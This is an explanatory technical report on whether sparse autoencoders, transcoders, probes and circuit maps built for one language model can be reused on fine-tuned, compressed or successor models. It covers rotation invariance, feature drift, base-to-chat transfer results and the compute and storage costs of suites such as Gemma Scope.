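# Reusing sparse autoencoders and other model-specific interpretability tools on newer models

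## What SAEs, transcoders, probes and circuit maps are, and why each is tied to one model

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), transcoders, probes and circuit maps are tools for studying how a language model gets from its input text to the next word. Researchers build them by running text through a trained model, recording the numbers it computes, and fitting a second system to those recordings. The second system fits the model that produced the recordings, but it may not fit another. Each time a new model arrives, a laboratory that has built such tools therefore has to work out how much it can reuse and how much it must rebuild.

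On December 19, 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2, a suite of SAEs and transcoders for every layer of its open Gemma 3 models. Gemma 4 followed about fifteen weeks later, on April 2, 2026, according to *Gemma 4 Explained*. By June, Neuronpedia (2026), a public site for browsing such tools, listed a separate set of SAEs for Gemma 4 from the researcher David Chanin. The question of reuse also arises when developers fine-tune a model, meaning that they train it further on a narrower body of data. *SAEs Usually Transfer*, a research update on what fine-tuning does to SAEs, warns that a new suite for every fine-tuned version may be prohibitively expensive.

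### What the tools compute

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In a transformer, the standard architecture, layers pass information through the residual stream, a running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, a small network that processes each token's vector separately. A checkpoint is one saved set of a model's weights, so a successor model, a fine-tuned version and an earlier snapshot from the same training run are all different checkpoints.

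The individual numbers in an activation are hard to read, because a single one tends to respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis: a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations, and it gets away with this because only a few concepts are present at once. An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, define it by an encoder and a decoder:

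$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

Here x is an activation with n entries, f(x) is a list of M values with M much larger than n, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Each of the M entries is a latent with two directions. The SAE takes the dot product of x with the latent's row of W_enc, the detecting direction, to determine whether the latent fires and how strongly. It then adds the latent's column of W_dec, the writing direction, to the reconstruction in proportion to that strength. The full set of directions is the dictionary. The function σ sets most latents to zero. In Gemma Scope 2 it is a JumpReLU, which leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold learned for that latent and returns zero otherwise. The TopK variant keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero.

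Training minimises a loss with two parts:

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \cdot \text{sparsity penalty}$$

The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty, which is the number of active latents in the version that McDougall and colleagues use and the sum of their values in the older one. λ sets how much error is accepted in exchange for sparsity. The loss does not directly reward meaningful latents, but researchers hope that training a dictionary to be both accurate and sparse will recover the directions the model uses. This is why "latent" and "feature" are separate terms. A latent is an entry in the dictionary, while a feature is a concept the model is thought to represent, and a latent may or may not capture one.

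A transcoder has the same encoder-decoder structure as an SAE, but it takes the vector that enters an MLP and predicts the MLP's output. Its latents therefore describe a step of computation, whereas an SAE's describe a state. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on activations from labelled examples to detect one property, such as whether a sentence is a complaint. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. To switch the language of a reply, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) built one in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* by subtracting the average activation on English tokens from the average on tokens of the target language.

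A circuit map is a graph that explains a model's output on a prompt or task in terms of latents or components and the influences between them. McDougall and colleagues describe a version that starts with every latent that fires on a prompt, then prunes the graph until only those that matter for a particular predicted token remain. Transcoders suit this work because the direct connection between two transcoder latents is linear when the attention patterns are held fixed, so its strength is easy to calculate.

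### How to measure whether a tool fits

Three numbers recur in the literature on SAEs. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. Unexplained variance, or FVU, is the reconstruction error divided by the error from always guessing the average activation x̄:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{E\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{E\,\|x-\bar{x}\|^2}$$

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) measures an SAE's reconstruction error. It is zero when the reconstruction is perfect and one when it is no better than always predicting the average activation. Explained variance is one minus FVU. On activations that the SAE never saw in training, FVU can exceed one, which makes explained variance negative.

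The third measure is the rise in prediction loss. The experimenter replaces the model's activation with the SAE's reconstruction, runs the remaining layers, and records how much worse the model predicts the next token. FVU treats all errors of the same size alike, whereas the rise in loss depends on whether later layers use what the reconstruction left out, so the two measures can give different results. McDougall and colleagues found roughly comparable FVU for SAEs on the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs, but splicing in the residual-stream SAEs consistently raised the loss more.

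Pruning deletes some of a model's weights so that it needs fewer resources to run. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports that a Gemma Scope SAE has an FVU of 0.011 and an L0 of 11.4 on the intact Gemma 3 1B, and an FVU of 0.077 and an L0 of 4.5 after the smallest half of the weights is removed. The SAE still explains about 92 percent of the variance, but its error is seven times as large and fewer than half as many features are active on average. These figures need to be compared with the same SAE's baseline on the intact model. The corresponding SAE for Gemma 2 2B has a baseline FVU of 0.267, so an FVU of 0.1 would be far worse than baseline for the Gemma 3 SAE but far better than baseline for the Gemma 2 SAE.

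### Why good reconstruction is not enough

None of these numbers measures whether a latent still means what it used to mean. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (Gupte, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof using a linear autoencoder, a simplified SAE without the sparsity step. The proof starts with a dictionary W whose directions are perpendicular and of length one, and rotates those directions among themselves to get W′ = WQ. The reconstruction depends only on WWᵀ, and W′W′ᵀ = WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ, so it stays the same even though the latent values change from z to Qᵀz.

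Suppose a model's activations have two dimensions, and the activation (1, 0) means "French". A dictionary with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) represents it with a single latent at strength 1. A dictionary with directions (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71) represents it with two latents, at strengths 0.71 and −0.71. Both reconstruct the activation exactly (up to rounding), but only the first dictionary has a latent that can accurately be labelled "French".

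A sparsity penalty does count against the second dictionary, which uses two latents where one would do, and Gupte and colleagues offer the argument only as proof that this can happen. The evidence so far on how much sparsity helps in practice is discouraging. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained SAEs with exactly 3,200 latents and a matching L0. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four SAE designs explained about 71 percent of the variance. Three of the four recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions, almost all of them common ones, and the best, TopK, recovered 43 percent.

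The true features in real activations are unknown, but researchers can check whether two SAEs trained on the same model learn the same latents. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on one layer of Gemma-2-2B with different amounts of data and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. At 50 million tokens, reconstruction was generally very close to the reference, but only 29 percent of the latents had a strict one-to-one match in the reference, even though the model was the same.

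Reconstruction can also stay accurate when the model does change, even if different latents are active. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) applied SAEs from base models to the chat versions of those models, and switching models by itself raised FVU by only 2 to 3 percent. But on tokens where the base and chat activations clearly diverged, between 10 and 50 percent of the latents active in either model were active in both. They interpret this as fine-tuning putting existing concepts to new uses. That may well be right, but FVU could also be this low if some latents had begun to respond to something else.

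For this reason, some studies also check each latent separately. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, ran the same tokens through a model before and after quantization (rounding the weights to save memory) and correlated each latent's values across the two runs. The study counted a latent as surviving if the correlation exceeded 0.9. With 7-bit weights, Gemma-2-2B became slightly better at predicting the test text, but 18.7 percent of its active latents did not survive. Correlation can also miss changes, because a latent can keep its firing pattern while the model stops using it. Benchmarks such as *SAEBench* (2025) therefore score reconstruction, concept detection and human readability separately.

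### Why the fit belongs to one checkpoint

An SAE's encoder is a fixed list of directions, and it works only as long as the model keeps representing the same information along them. Training does little to preserve those directions, because it optimizes the model's output, and many different internal arrangements can produce the same output.

Rotation is the clearest case. If the residual stream is a row vector h and the next layer multiplies it by a weight matrix W, then rotating every activation by a matrix Q and replacing W with QᵀW leaves the result unchanged, because (hQ)(QᵀW) = hW. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) checks this numerically and finds agreement to about fourteen decimal places. Rotating the activations without changing the weights does change the model's function. *ARO* (2026) extends the argument to a whole transformer. Applying the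 same rotation to every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream preserves the model's function, so no behavioural test could distinguish the two versions.

An SAE can stop working when a model's coordinates change, even if its behavior stays the same. Suppose a model has a two-dimensional residual stream, and an SAE latent has the detecting direction (1, 0) and a threshold of 0.5. On the activation (1, 0.2) the dot product is 1, so the latent fires. If we rotate the model's coordinates by 90 degrees and adjust its weights to match, the same content appears as (−0.2, 1). The dot product is now −0.2, so the latent doesn't fire, even though the model still represents the concept and uses it as before. Rotating the activation back, or changing the detecting direction to (0, 1), would make the latent fire again.

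The latent can also fire on the wrong content, which is harder to notice than its silence. In the old coordinates, (0, −1) represented something else and did not activate the latent. The rotation moves that content to (1, 0), so the latent now fires on it at full strength and still carries its old label. A probe with weights (1, 0) fails in the same way. Adding a steering vector of (1, 0) to the rotated model has the effect that adding (0, −1) had on the old one. A transcoder's input and output directions can both stop matching the model, and the MLP it imitates may also have come to compute something different. A circuit map has the problems of every latent in it, and its arrows depend on the weights of the checkpoint used to calculate them.

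Real models are not quite this free. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, published by Anthropic, reports that some coordinate axes carry special significance in trained transformers. It tentatively attributes this to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which scales its updates separately for each coordinate. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) adds that the gains in a model's normalization steps, which also act on one coordinate at a time, can fix the axes. This helps only a little with reusing an SAE, because a preference for some axes does not determine which concept ends up on which axis. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) found that SAEs moved between small models trained from different random starts did worse than guessing the average until a single fitted rotation restored their performance.

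How closely a tool is tied to its original model depends on how the new checkpoint was made. A successor trained from scratch starts from fresh random weights, so its coordinates need not match its predecessor's. A fine-tuned version starts from the old weights and tends to keep the old coordinates, which is why researchers often use one SAE on both. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) uses an SAE with 2.1 million latents, trained on the base model of GPT-4o and then applied to post-trained versions. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) goes further, using an unchanged Gemma Scope 2 SAE to measure the effects of fine-tuning and treating any shift in its latents as a real shift in the model's representations. This assumes that fine-tuning leaves the coordinates in place. As the rotation example shows, the latents would shift sharply even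 if the model had only changed coordinates.

Snapshots from a single training run can also differ greatly. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) studies the unembedding matrix, which turns a model's last activation into a score for every possible token. An SAE fitted to that matrix at the end of training failed on early snapshots of the same run.

A more basic obstacle between generations is that the models' shapes often differ. Activations in Gemma 3 1B have 1,152 entries, and an encoder built for them cannot multiply a vector of another length. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers and Llama-3-8B has 32, so someone has to decide which layers correspond. Chen and colleagues had to do this even within one family, and found that the best match for layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B was layer 33 of the 9B model. Tokenizers also differ. If one tokenizer keeps a word as a single token and another splits it into three, the two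 models' activations no longer pair up one to one, and a latent that fired on the whole word may have nothing equivalent to fire on.

The parts inside a layer can also change. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* model page, the 26B Gemma 4 model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through 8 of 128 small networks plus one that all tokens share. A transcoder that imitates a single MLP has no direct counterpart there. *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, June 2026) presents a version with no separate image encoder. Pieces of a picture enter that language model almost directly, whereas Gemma Scope 2's SAEs learned from text.

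### What could survive a change of model

"Reusing" an interpretability tool can mean several things, and some kinds of reuse keep working on newer models longer than others. One is reusing the tool's weights, meaning an SAE's W_enc and W_dec matrices, a probe's coefficients or a steering vector. A rotation of the model's activation space breaks these weights. They also account for most of the cost, since McDougall and colleagues note that a comprehensive SAE suite remains costly compared with probes or steering vectors.

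Labels are the descriptions that people or language models attach to latents. In the automated method that McDougall and colleagues use, a language model reads passages on which a latent fires and passages on which it does not, then writes an explanation. A model then tries to identify, using only the explanation, which passages in a shuffled list make the latent fire. The label is ordinary text, so it can be attached to any latent on any model, but whether it is true depends on the latent.

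Labelled data and training code carry over to new models much more easily than the trained tools do. A collection of messages labelled "complaint" or "not a complaint" contains no directions or coordinates from a particular model. To get a probe for a new model, researchers run the messages through it, record the activations and fit the classifier again, which takes little work once the messages are labelled. An SAE needs no labelled examples, so its reusable parts are the training text and script, but running the script again takes most of the original compute.

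Scientific findings about one model can also be reused on the next, as hypotheses to test. For example, earlier work had found that a single direction in a chat model's activations controls whether it refuses a request, and Galichin and colleagues could start from that result. Findings cost nothing to copy, so the financial question is about weights, labels and data.

Reusing one part of an SAE does not preserve the others. If a laboratory keeps its text and code but trains a new SAE from scratch, it gets working weights, but latent 4,021 in the new dictionary has no connection with latent 4,021 in the old one. The old labels are useless until someone matches the latents in the two dictionaries. If the laboratory instead continues training from the old weights, the latents keep their numbers and labels. This is more convenient but possibly more dangerous, because some of those labels may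 no longer be true.

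## What a suite costs to build

A laboratory that cannot reuse its old suite has to build a new one, and developers have published little about what that costs. Among the large open suites, only the original Gemma Scope has a published compute total. That total and the suite's training details give a rough idea of what the money is spent on and how much a laboratory could save on a second suite.

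### The main open suites

A suite's size depends on how many layers it covers, how many places (sites) it covers within each layer, and how many latents each SAE has (its width). *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) covers three sites in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, namely the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. It also includes SAEs for three layers of the 27B model and three layers of the 9B chat model, and one set of transcoders for the 2B model. The main release has more than 400 SAEs, with over 30 million latents in total. Most of the SAEs come in several versions with different sparsities, which brings the number of SAEs to more than 2,000.

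*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) comprises 256 SAEs and transcoders trained on Llama 3.1 8B, one for each combination of 32 layers, four sites and two widths. Gemma Scope 2 covers five sizes of Gemma 3, each in a base and a chat version. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, every layer has SAEs at three sites and two kinds of transcoder, each in two widths and two sparsities. That makes 20 tools per layer, not counting the wider sweeps on four selected layers of each model.

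The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers seven of Alibaba's Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, including two mixture-of-experts models, but only at the residual stream, with two SAEs per layer. A month later, He, Wang and colleagues described a suite for the chat versions of three Qwen3 models in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) and promised to release the weights in the following months.

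| Suite | Date | Models | Coverage | Widths | Number of tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | July 2024 | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, part of 27B | Every layer of 2B and 9B, three sites | 16K to 1M | Over 400 (over 2,000 with sparsity variants) |
| Llama Scope | October 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | Every layer, four sites | 32K and 128K | 256 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | December 2025 | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B, base and chat | Every layer, three sites plus transcoders; some multi-layer tools | 16K and 262K, up to 1M on four layers | 20 per layer, plus sweeps |
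| Qwen-Scope | May 2026 | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | Every layer, residual stream | 32K to 128K | 544 |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | June 2026 | Qwen3 1.7B and 4B, part of 8B | Every layer of 1.7B and 4B, three sites | 16K and 65K (for 1.7B) | No total given |

Smaller sets exist for other models. David Chanin's June 2026 release for Gemma 4 includes SAEs with 131K latents for the 31B model and 65K latents for the much smaller E2B. Both are on Neuronpedia, which lists the E2B SAEs on its *Gemma-4-E2B* (2026) page. *gemma-loupe* has one SAE for each of E2B's 35 layers. For gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, Neuronpedia's *GPT-OSS-20B* (2025) page lists residual-stream SAEs by Andy Arditi. The largest Llama model with open SAEs, among those covered here, is the 70B, in Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. None of these sets matches the coverage of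 Gemma Scope 2, so a researcher who moves from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 has a less complete set of tools.

### The one published total

The announcement of the first suite, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), puts its compute at about 15 percent of what it took to train Gemma 2 9B. Lieberum and colleagues give the cost as over 20 percent of the training compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. These figures agree. The usual estimate of training compute is six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, two for running the model forward and four for working out the updates. The Gemma Team (2024), in *Gemma 2*, give the 9B model's size as 9.24 billion parameters, including the embeddings, and its training data as 8 trillion tokens:

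$$6 \times (9.24 \times 10^{9}) \times (8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 4.4 \times 10^{23}$$

Training Gemma Scope took about 15 percent of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B, or about 6.7 × 10²² operations. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so at six operations per parameter per token, its training took an estimated 3.15 × 10²³ operations. Gemma Scope therefore used about 21 percent as much compute as GPT-3.

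The 15 percent figure depends heavily on what counts as training compute, though. Gemma 2 9B learned by distillation, that is, by matching the predictions of a larger model, and Google DeepMind leaves out the compute that produced those predictions. If the larger model was Gemma 2 27B, as a remark in *Gemma 2* suggests, running it over 8 trillion tokens would have taken about as much compute as training the 9B model. Including that compute would put Gemma Scope's share under 8 percent.

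The share also tends to fall as models grow. By the six-operation rule, the 131K-wide SAEs for every layer and site of the 9B model, at five sparsities each, took about 6 percent of that model's training compute. Equivalent coverage of the 27B model would have taken more compute, but only about 2 percent of what was used to train it, because the 27B model is three times as large and was trained on 13 trillion tokens. This assumes that a larger model doesn't need a wider dictionary, which is doubtful. Still, "15 percent of training" is a poor rule of thumb for the compute needed to build a suite for a frontier model.

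### Where the compute goes

An SAE can be larger than the part of the model it describes. With 131K latents, an SAE on the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B has about 940 million parameters, while an average layer of the model has about 200 million. Training the SAE is practical because it takes 8 billion tokens, a thousandth of the number used to train the model. Lieberum and colleagues report that one batch of 4,096 activations took 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. At that speed, training on 8 billion tokens takes about a day.

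Most of the suite's compute went to training SAEs at several sparsity levels for each setting. Lieberum and colleagues list the layers, widths and token counts of their SAEs, and by the six-operation rule, training one SAE at each of those settings takes about 1.2 × 10²² operations. They released about five sparsity levels per setting, which raises the estimate to roughly 6 × 10²², or nine tenths of the published total. The estimate is rough because the number of sparsity levels may vary, but it suggests that nothing else used much of the compute. A laboratory that wanted only one sparsity level could have covered the same layers and widths with about a fifth of the compute.

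Width matters nearly as much. Training a million-latent SAE on 16 billion tokens takes about 256 times as much compute as training a 16K-wide one on 4 billion. Lieberum and colleagues trained million-latent SAEs on only three layers of Gemma 2 9B, but at any one sparsity level, those three took about six times as much compute as all 126 of the model's 16K-wide SAEs.

Some of what developers learn from building one suite carries over to the next. Lieberum and colleagues tested several values of one training setting on multiple layers and sites to find a good one. McDougall and colleagues then used the same value, learning rate and batch size throughout Gemma Scope 2. They also scaled activations to a standard size before training, so that settings carry over more reliably between layers. This saves trial runs, but users still want several widths and sparsities, so most of the repeated training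 is still needed.

### Running the model and storing its activations

The share of compute spent running the language model depends on how many SAEs train on the activations from each run. One pass through Gemma 2 9B takes about 18 billion operations per token, roughly three times as many as training a 131K-wide SAE on that token. But a single pass produces activations for every layer and site, and if the developers save them, SAEs of every width and sparsity can train on them. Running all the Gemma 2 models once over the text that Gemma Scope needed would take about 10²¹ operations, less than 2 percent of the total.

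That saving requires a lot of disk space. Lieberum and colleagues stored each number at 32-bit precision, so the activations for 8 billion tokens at one site in one layer of the 9B model took up about 100 tebibytes. Storing activations for every site and layer of the 2B and 9B models took about 17 pebibytes, and the whole project took about 20. They calculated that keeping activations for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. They would prefer to regenerate activations if disk space is limited or if the developers know in advance exactly which settings they want.

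Stored activations also have to reach the chips quickly. An SAE is a shallow network that finishes each training step fast, so training just one on Gemma 2 9B requires reading more than a gibibyte per second from disk. Lieberum and colleagues built shared servers that read each stretch of data once and passed it to several training jobs. Before that, they shuffled the activations in groups of about a million. Shuffling is necessary because tokens from the same document tend to have similar activations, so an SAE trained on them in order would learn from less varied data at each step.

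He, Shu and colleagues trained the Llama Scope SAEs without storing activations permanently, because a token of text takes up two bytes while its activation in Llama 3.1 8B takes up about 8,000 at 16-bit precision. The language model fills a temporary buffer with activations, the SAE trains on random samples from it, and the model refills the buffer once the SAE has used half of it. A single Nvidia A100 GPU is enough to train an SAE on an 8B model this way, so a university group can do it.

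Because they didn't store activations, He, Shu and colleagues had to generate the same ones twice to train SAEs of two widths at the same site. A full pass through Llama 3.1 8B takes about ten times as many operations per token as training a 32K-wide SAE, so for narrow SAEs most of the compute can go into running the language model. Regenerating activations suits a laboratory that needs a few SAEs on a new model, but storing them is better for building a whole suite.

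### Evaluation and labels

The standard measurements add little to the compute needed to build a suite. Lieberum and colleagues computed reconstruction error and the rise in prediction loss on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 2 million tokens per SAE, compared with the billions used in training. Even for more than 2,000 SAEs, this is well under 1 percent of the compute. He, Shu and colleagues used 50 million tokens, which is still modest. Testing whether people can understand the latents is slower. Lieberum and colleagues reproduced an earlier study's human ratings for a subset of their SAEs.

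The cost of labelling latents is harder to estimate. For each of 768 latents, He, Shu and colleagues gave GPT-4o the 20 passages that activated the latent most strongly. GPT-4o described the pattern and rated its consistency from 1 to 5. They found about 10 percent of the latents uninterpretable, but they give no cost per latent. The cost depends mainly on the length of the passages and the price of the model that processes them. At 100 tokens per passage, each label requires 2,000 tokens of input, so labelling Gemma Scope's 30 million latents would require 60 billion. That is several times as many tokens as any single Gemma Scope SAE was trained on. A large commercial model would have to process all of them, and checking the labels would add to the cost.

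Small projects therefore tend to label only a sample. Kruger's *60 Layers of Interpretability* released SAEs for all 60 layers of Gemma 4 31B, with 43,008 latents per layer. Only 50 latents per layer have labels, written independently by Claude and GPT-4o. This comes to 3,000 of about 2.6 million latents, or roughly one in 860. Rebuilding so few labels for the next model costs little, but replacing the labels in a fully labelled suite would cost much more.

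### Why multi-layer tools cost more

An ordinary SAE covers only one layer, so a concept that persists through ten layers may appear as ten separate latents. Multi-layer tools are meant to represent it once. Gemma Scope 2 includes crosscoders trained on four layers at a time. Each crosscoder latent reads from one layer and can write to that layer and any later one in the set. Gemma Scope 2 also includes cross-layer transcoders, which take the inputs of every MLP in the model and predict all of their outputs. On one test prompt, McDougall and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders needed fewer latents than single-layer ones to account for the same share of the influence on a prediction, which makes the circuit map smaller.

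The extra cost comes from the writing directions. Suppose a model has L layers, that m latents read from each of them, and that an activation has n entries. The latents that read from the first layer need a writing direction for all L layers, those that read from the second need L − 1, and so on. The total number of decoder weights is therefore

$$mn\,(L + (L-1) + \dots + 1) = mn\,\frac{L(L+1)}{2}$$

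Separate single-layer transcoders would need only mnL decoder weights. For the 26 layers of Gemma 3 1B, that is 26 blocks of mn weights, compared with 351 for the multi-layer decoder. Doubling the depth to 52 layers would roughly quadruple the multi-layer decoder, to 1,378 blocks.

If the chips multiply every latent by every weight, the number of operations also grows with the square of the number of layers. But most latents are zero on any given token, so most of these multiplications are unnecessary. McDougall and colleagues used sparse kernels, low-level routines that process only the active latents. If 100 latents are active on a token regardless of the model's depth, and each writes to at most L layers, the decoder adds at most 100 × L directions, so the work grows in proportion to L. McDougall and colleagues report roughly linear growth.

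Even with sparse kernels, the whole decoder must stay in memory because any latent might be active on the next token. McDougall and colleagues had to split it across many devices. They started the multi-layer tools from single-layer ones to save training time, but still built cross-layer transcoders only for the 270M and 1B models. The larger models have crosscoders on four layers.

Using these tools also takes compute. Google DeepMind warns in its release notes that circuit analysis can require a great deal of compute on larger models, and suggests that users may prefer transcoders with 16K latents to those with 262K. A laboratory planning a new suite for circuit maps might therefore save money by leaving out the widest transcoders, though it would lose some detail.

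### What the other suites disclose

When it announced Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind reported storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion parameters. The storage is nearly five times that of the first Gemma Scope, but the cost of training is hard to estimate without token counts or a compute total. He, Shu and colleagues describe their hardware requirements for Llama Scope, but not the total compute or the number of training tokens. *Qwen-Scope* gives no figure for compute, storage or tokens in its account of training. He, Wang and colleagues report using 14 Nvidia H20 GPUs, but not for how long.

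Based on their widths and layer counts, Llama Scope has roughly 170 billion parameters and Qwen-Scope roughly 250 billion. If each SAE had trained on 8 billion tokens, as Gemma Scope's 131K-wide ones did, training would have taken about 8 × 10²¹ operations for Llama Scope and 1.2 × 10²² for Qwen-Scope. Both are less than a fifth of Gemma Scope's total, mainly because these suites have only one or two sparsity levels. The estimates leave out the compute for running the language models, which would be substantial for Llama Scope, and the true token counts could be quite different. Still, they suggest that a laboratory can cover every layer of a model with far less compute than Gemma Scope used.

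### How a probe compares

A linear probe on the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 weights and a bias term. If a laboratory trains one on 10,000 messages of 100 tokens each, running the model over them takes about 2 × 10¹⁶ operations, or a few minutes on one A100. Fitting the probe takes far less compute. At ten seconds per message, a person needs about 28 hours to label them all. Labelling therefore takes almost all the time, and the laboratory can reuse the labelled messages for the next model.

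The comparison isn't entirely fair to SAEs, because a probe detects only the property it was trained on. A laboratory that wants to monitor 200 properties has to think of all 200 and get labels for each. SAEs are trained without labels, and Google DeepMind points out that they can reveal structure researchers did not predict.

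## Using an old SAE unchanged on a modified version of its model

Running an old SAE unchanged on a new checkpoint takes no training compute, although someone still has to check whether the results are any good. It is most likely to work on a checkpoint derived from the SAE's original model, such as a fine-tuned or compressed version, because these tend to keep the original model's activation coordinates.

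### From base models to chat models

Developers turn a base model, which is trained only to continue text, into a chat model by fine-tuning it on conversations and on judgements of which replies are better. In 2024, researchers trained SAEs on a middle layer of each of three small base models and ran them on the chat versions. On Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the base SAE preserved the chat model's predictions about as well as an SAE trained on the chat model. It failed on the first-generation Gemma 2B, probably because the base and chat versions of that model have unusually different weights.

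Even on Mistral and Qwen, the base SAEs couldn't reconstruct a few extremely large activations. These occurred on fewer than 1 percent of tokens, mainly the start-of-text marker and some line breaks. But the errors spread through the later layers, so the researchers excluded these tokens from most measurements. Brief further training on 5 million tokens fixed the problem for Mistral.

Another test that year used models fine-tuned for narrower tasks. On a version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned for mathematics, the old SAE's explained variance fell from 0.68 to 0.58, but using the SAE raised prediction loss by almost the same amount as before. On a version of the first-generation Gemma 2B fine-tuned to write Python, the old SAE reconstructed activations far less accurately than simply guessing their average would have. That version was fine-tuned from the chat model, so it was two rounds of fine-tuning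 away from the model the SAE was trained on.

Some warning was visible in the activations. The cosine similarity between the original and fine-tuned models' activations averaged 0.96 for Mistral and 0.67 for Gemma, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular. This check is quick and can be done before running any SAE, but a high value is weaker evidence than it looks, as a later example shows.

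Galichin and colleagues tested a wider range of models: Gemma 2 (2B and 9B), Llama 3 (3B and 8B) and Qwen2.5 (3B and 7B). For each base model, they trained SAEs with 65,536 latents at about 35, 55 and 75 percent of the model's depth, using 2 billion tokens of web text. To separate the effect of new text from the effect of a new model, they measured FVU for the base model on web text, the base model on conversations, and the chat model on conversations.

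Switching to conversations raised FVU by about 5 percent, and switching models added another 2 to 3 percent. Most of the increase therefore had nothing to do with fine-tuning, since the SAEs were trained on web pages and would have done worse on conversations even with the original model. Galichin and colleagues don't specify whether these figures are percentage points or relative increases. An FVU of 0.20 would rise to between 0.27 and 0.28 if they are percentage points, and to about 0.215 if they are relative.

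The Qwen2.5 SAEs lost very little in any setting. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in the base models' training data. If they are right, SAEs should transfer more easily to chat models whose base models were pretrained on a lot of conversation.

They also trained SAEs directly on the chat models, and the transferred SAEs had about 9 percent higher FVU than these. The chat SAEs were trained on only 0.5 billion tokens, a quarter as many as the base SAEs, so equal training might widen the gap. It probably wouldn't widen it much, since Ghosh and colleagues found that reconstruction stops improving much after far fewer tokens. Training a new SAE for each chat version therefore seems hard to justify for reconstruction alone.

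### Feature drift

Galichin and colleagues argue that these results can't be fully explained by fine-tuning barely changing the activations. They ran 10 million tokens of web text through both versions of each model and compared the activations token by token. On a typical model, cosine similarity was below 0.9 on 13 percent of tokens in the early and late layers and 17 percent in the middle layer. They then examined how well the base SAEs performed on those tokens.

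Their first measure, the explained ratio, divides the SAE's error on the chat activation by the distance between the chat and base activations:

$$\text{ER} = \frac{\|x_{chat} - \hat{x}_{chat}\|^2}{\|x_{chat} - x_{base}\|^2}$$

A ratio below 1 means the reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is, so the SAE must be capturing some of what fine-tuning changed. The ratios ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

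This test is not very demanding, because it uses only tokens on which the two activations are far apart. The squared distance between two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.9 is 2(1 − 0.9) = 0.2 times their squared length. On such a token, an SAE passes if its squared error is less than a fifth of the activation's squared length, a threshold many SAEs could meet.

The second measure, the intersection ratio, compares the sets of latents that fire in the two models:

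$$\text{IR} = \frac{|F_{base} \cap F_{chat}|}{|F_{base} \cup F_{chat}|}$$

This is the overlap of 10 to 50 percent mentioned earlier. These SAEs activate 100 latents on each token, so the two models share about 18 of them at 10 percent overlap and about 67 at 50 percent.

Galichin and colleagues use the term "feature drift" for this change in when existing latents fire. Some of the drift might come from the SAE's design, because in a TopK SAE a slight change in the activation can switch latents near the cut-off on or off. Galichin and colleagues don't report how much overlap would remain after a random change of the same size, so it is hard to tell how much of the drift reflects a meaningful change in the model.

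Whatever its cause, drift can make old labels misleading. Suppose a dictionary has one latent with direction (1, 0), labelled "recipes", and another with direction (0, 1), labelled "crime fiction". On a user's question about poisons, the base model's activation is (2, 0) and the chat model's is (0, 2). The SAE reconstructs both perfectly, so FVU is zero for both. But if fine-tuning has made the chat model use the second direction for dangerous questions in general, the label "crime fiction" is now misleading. Someone has to look at the text on which the latent fires in the chat model to discover this.

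To find latents related to refusal in Gemma 2 2B, Galichin and colleagues looked for ones that fire more on harmful requests than on harmless ones. Using the same base SAE, they made one list of 64 from the base model's activations and another from the chat model's. Only 5 latents appeared on both lists. A direction built from the chat model's list strongly affected whether the chat model refused, while one built from the base model's list had much less effect. A researcher who picked "refusal latents" on the base model and then monitored them in the chat model would have missed most of the latents on the chat model's list.

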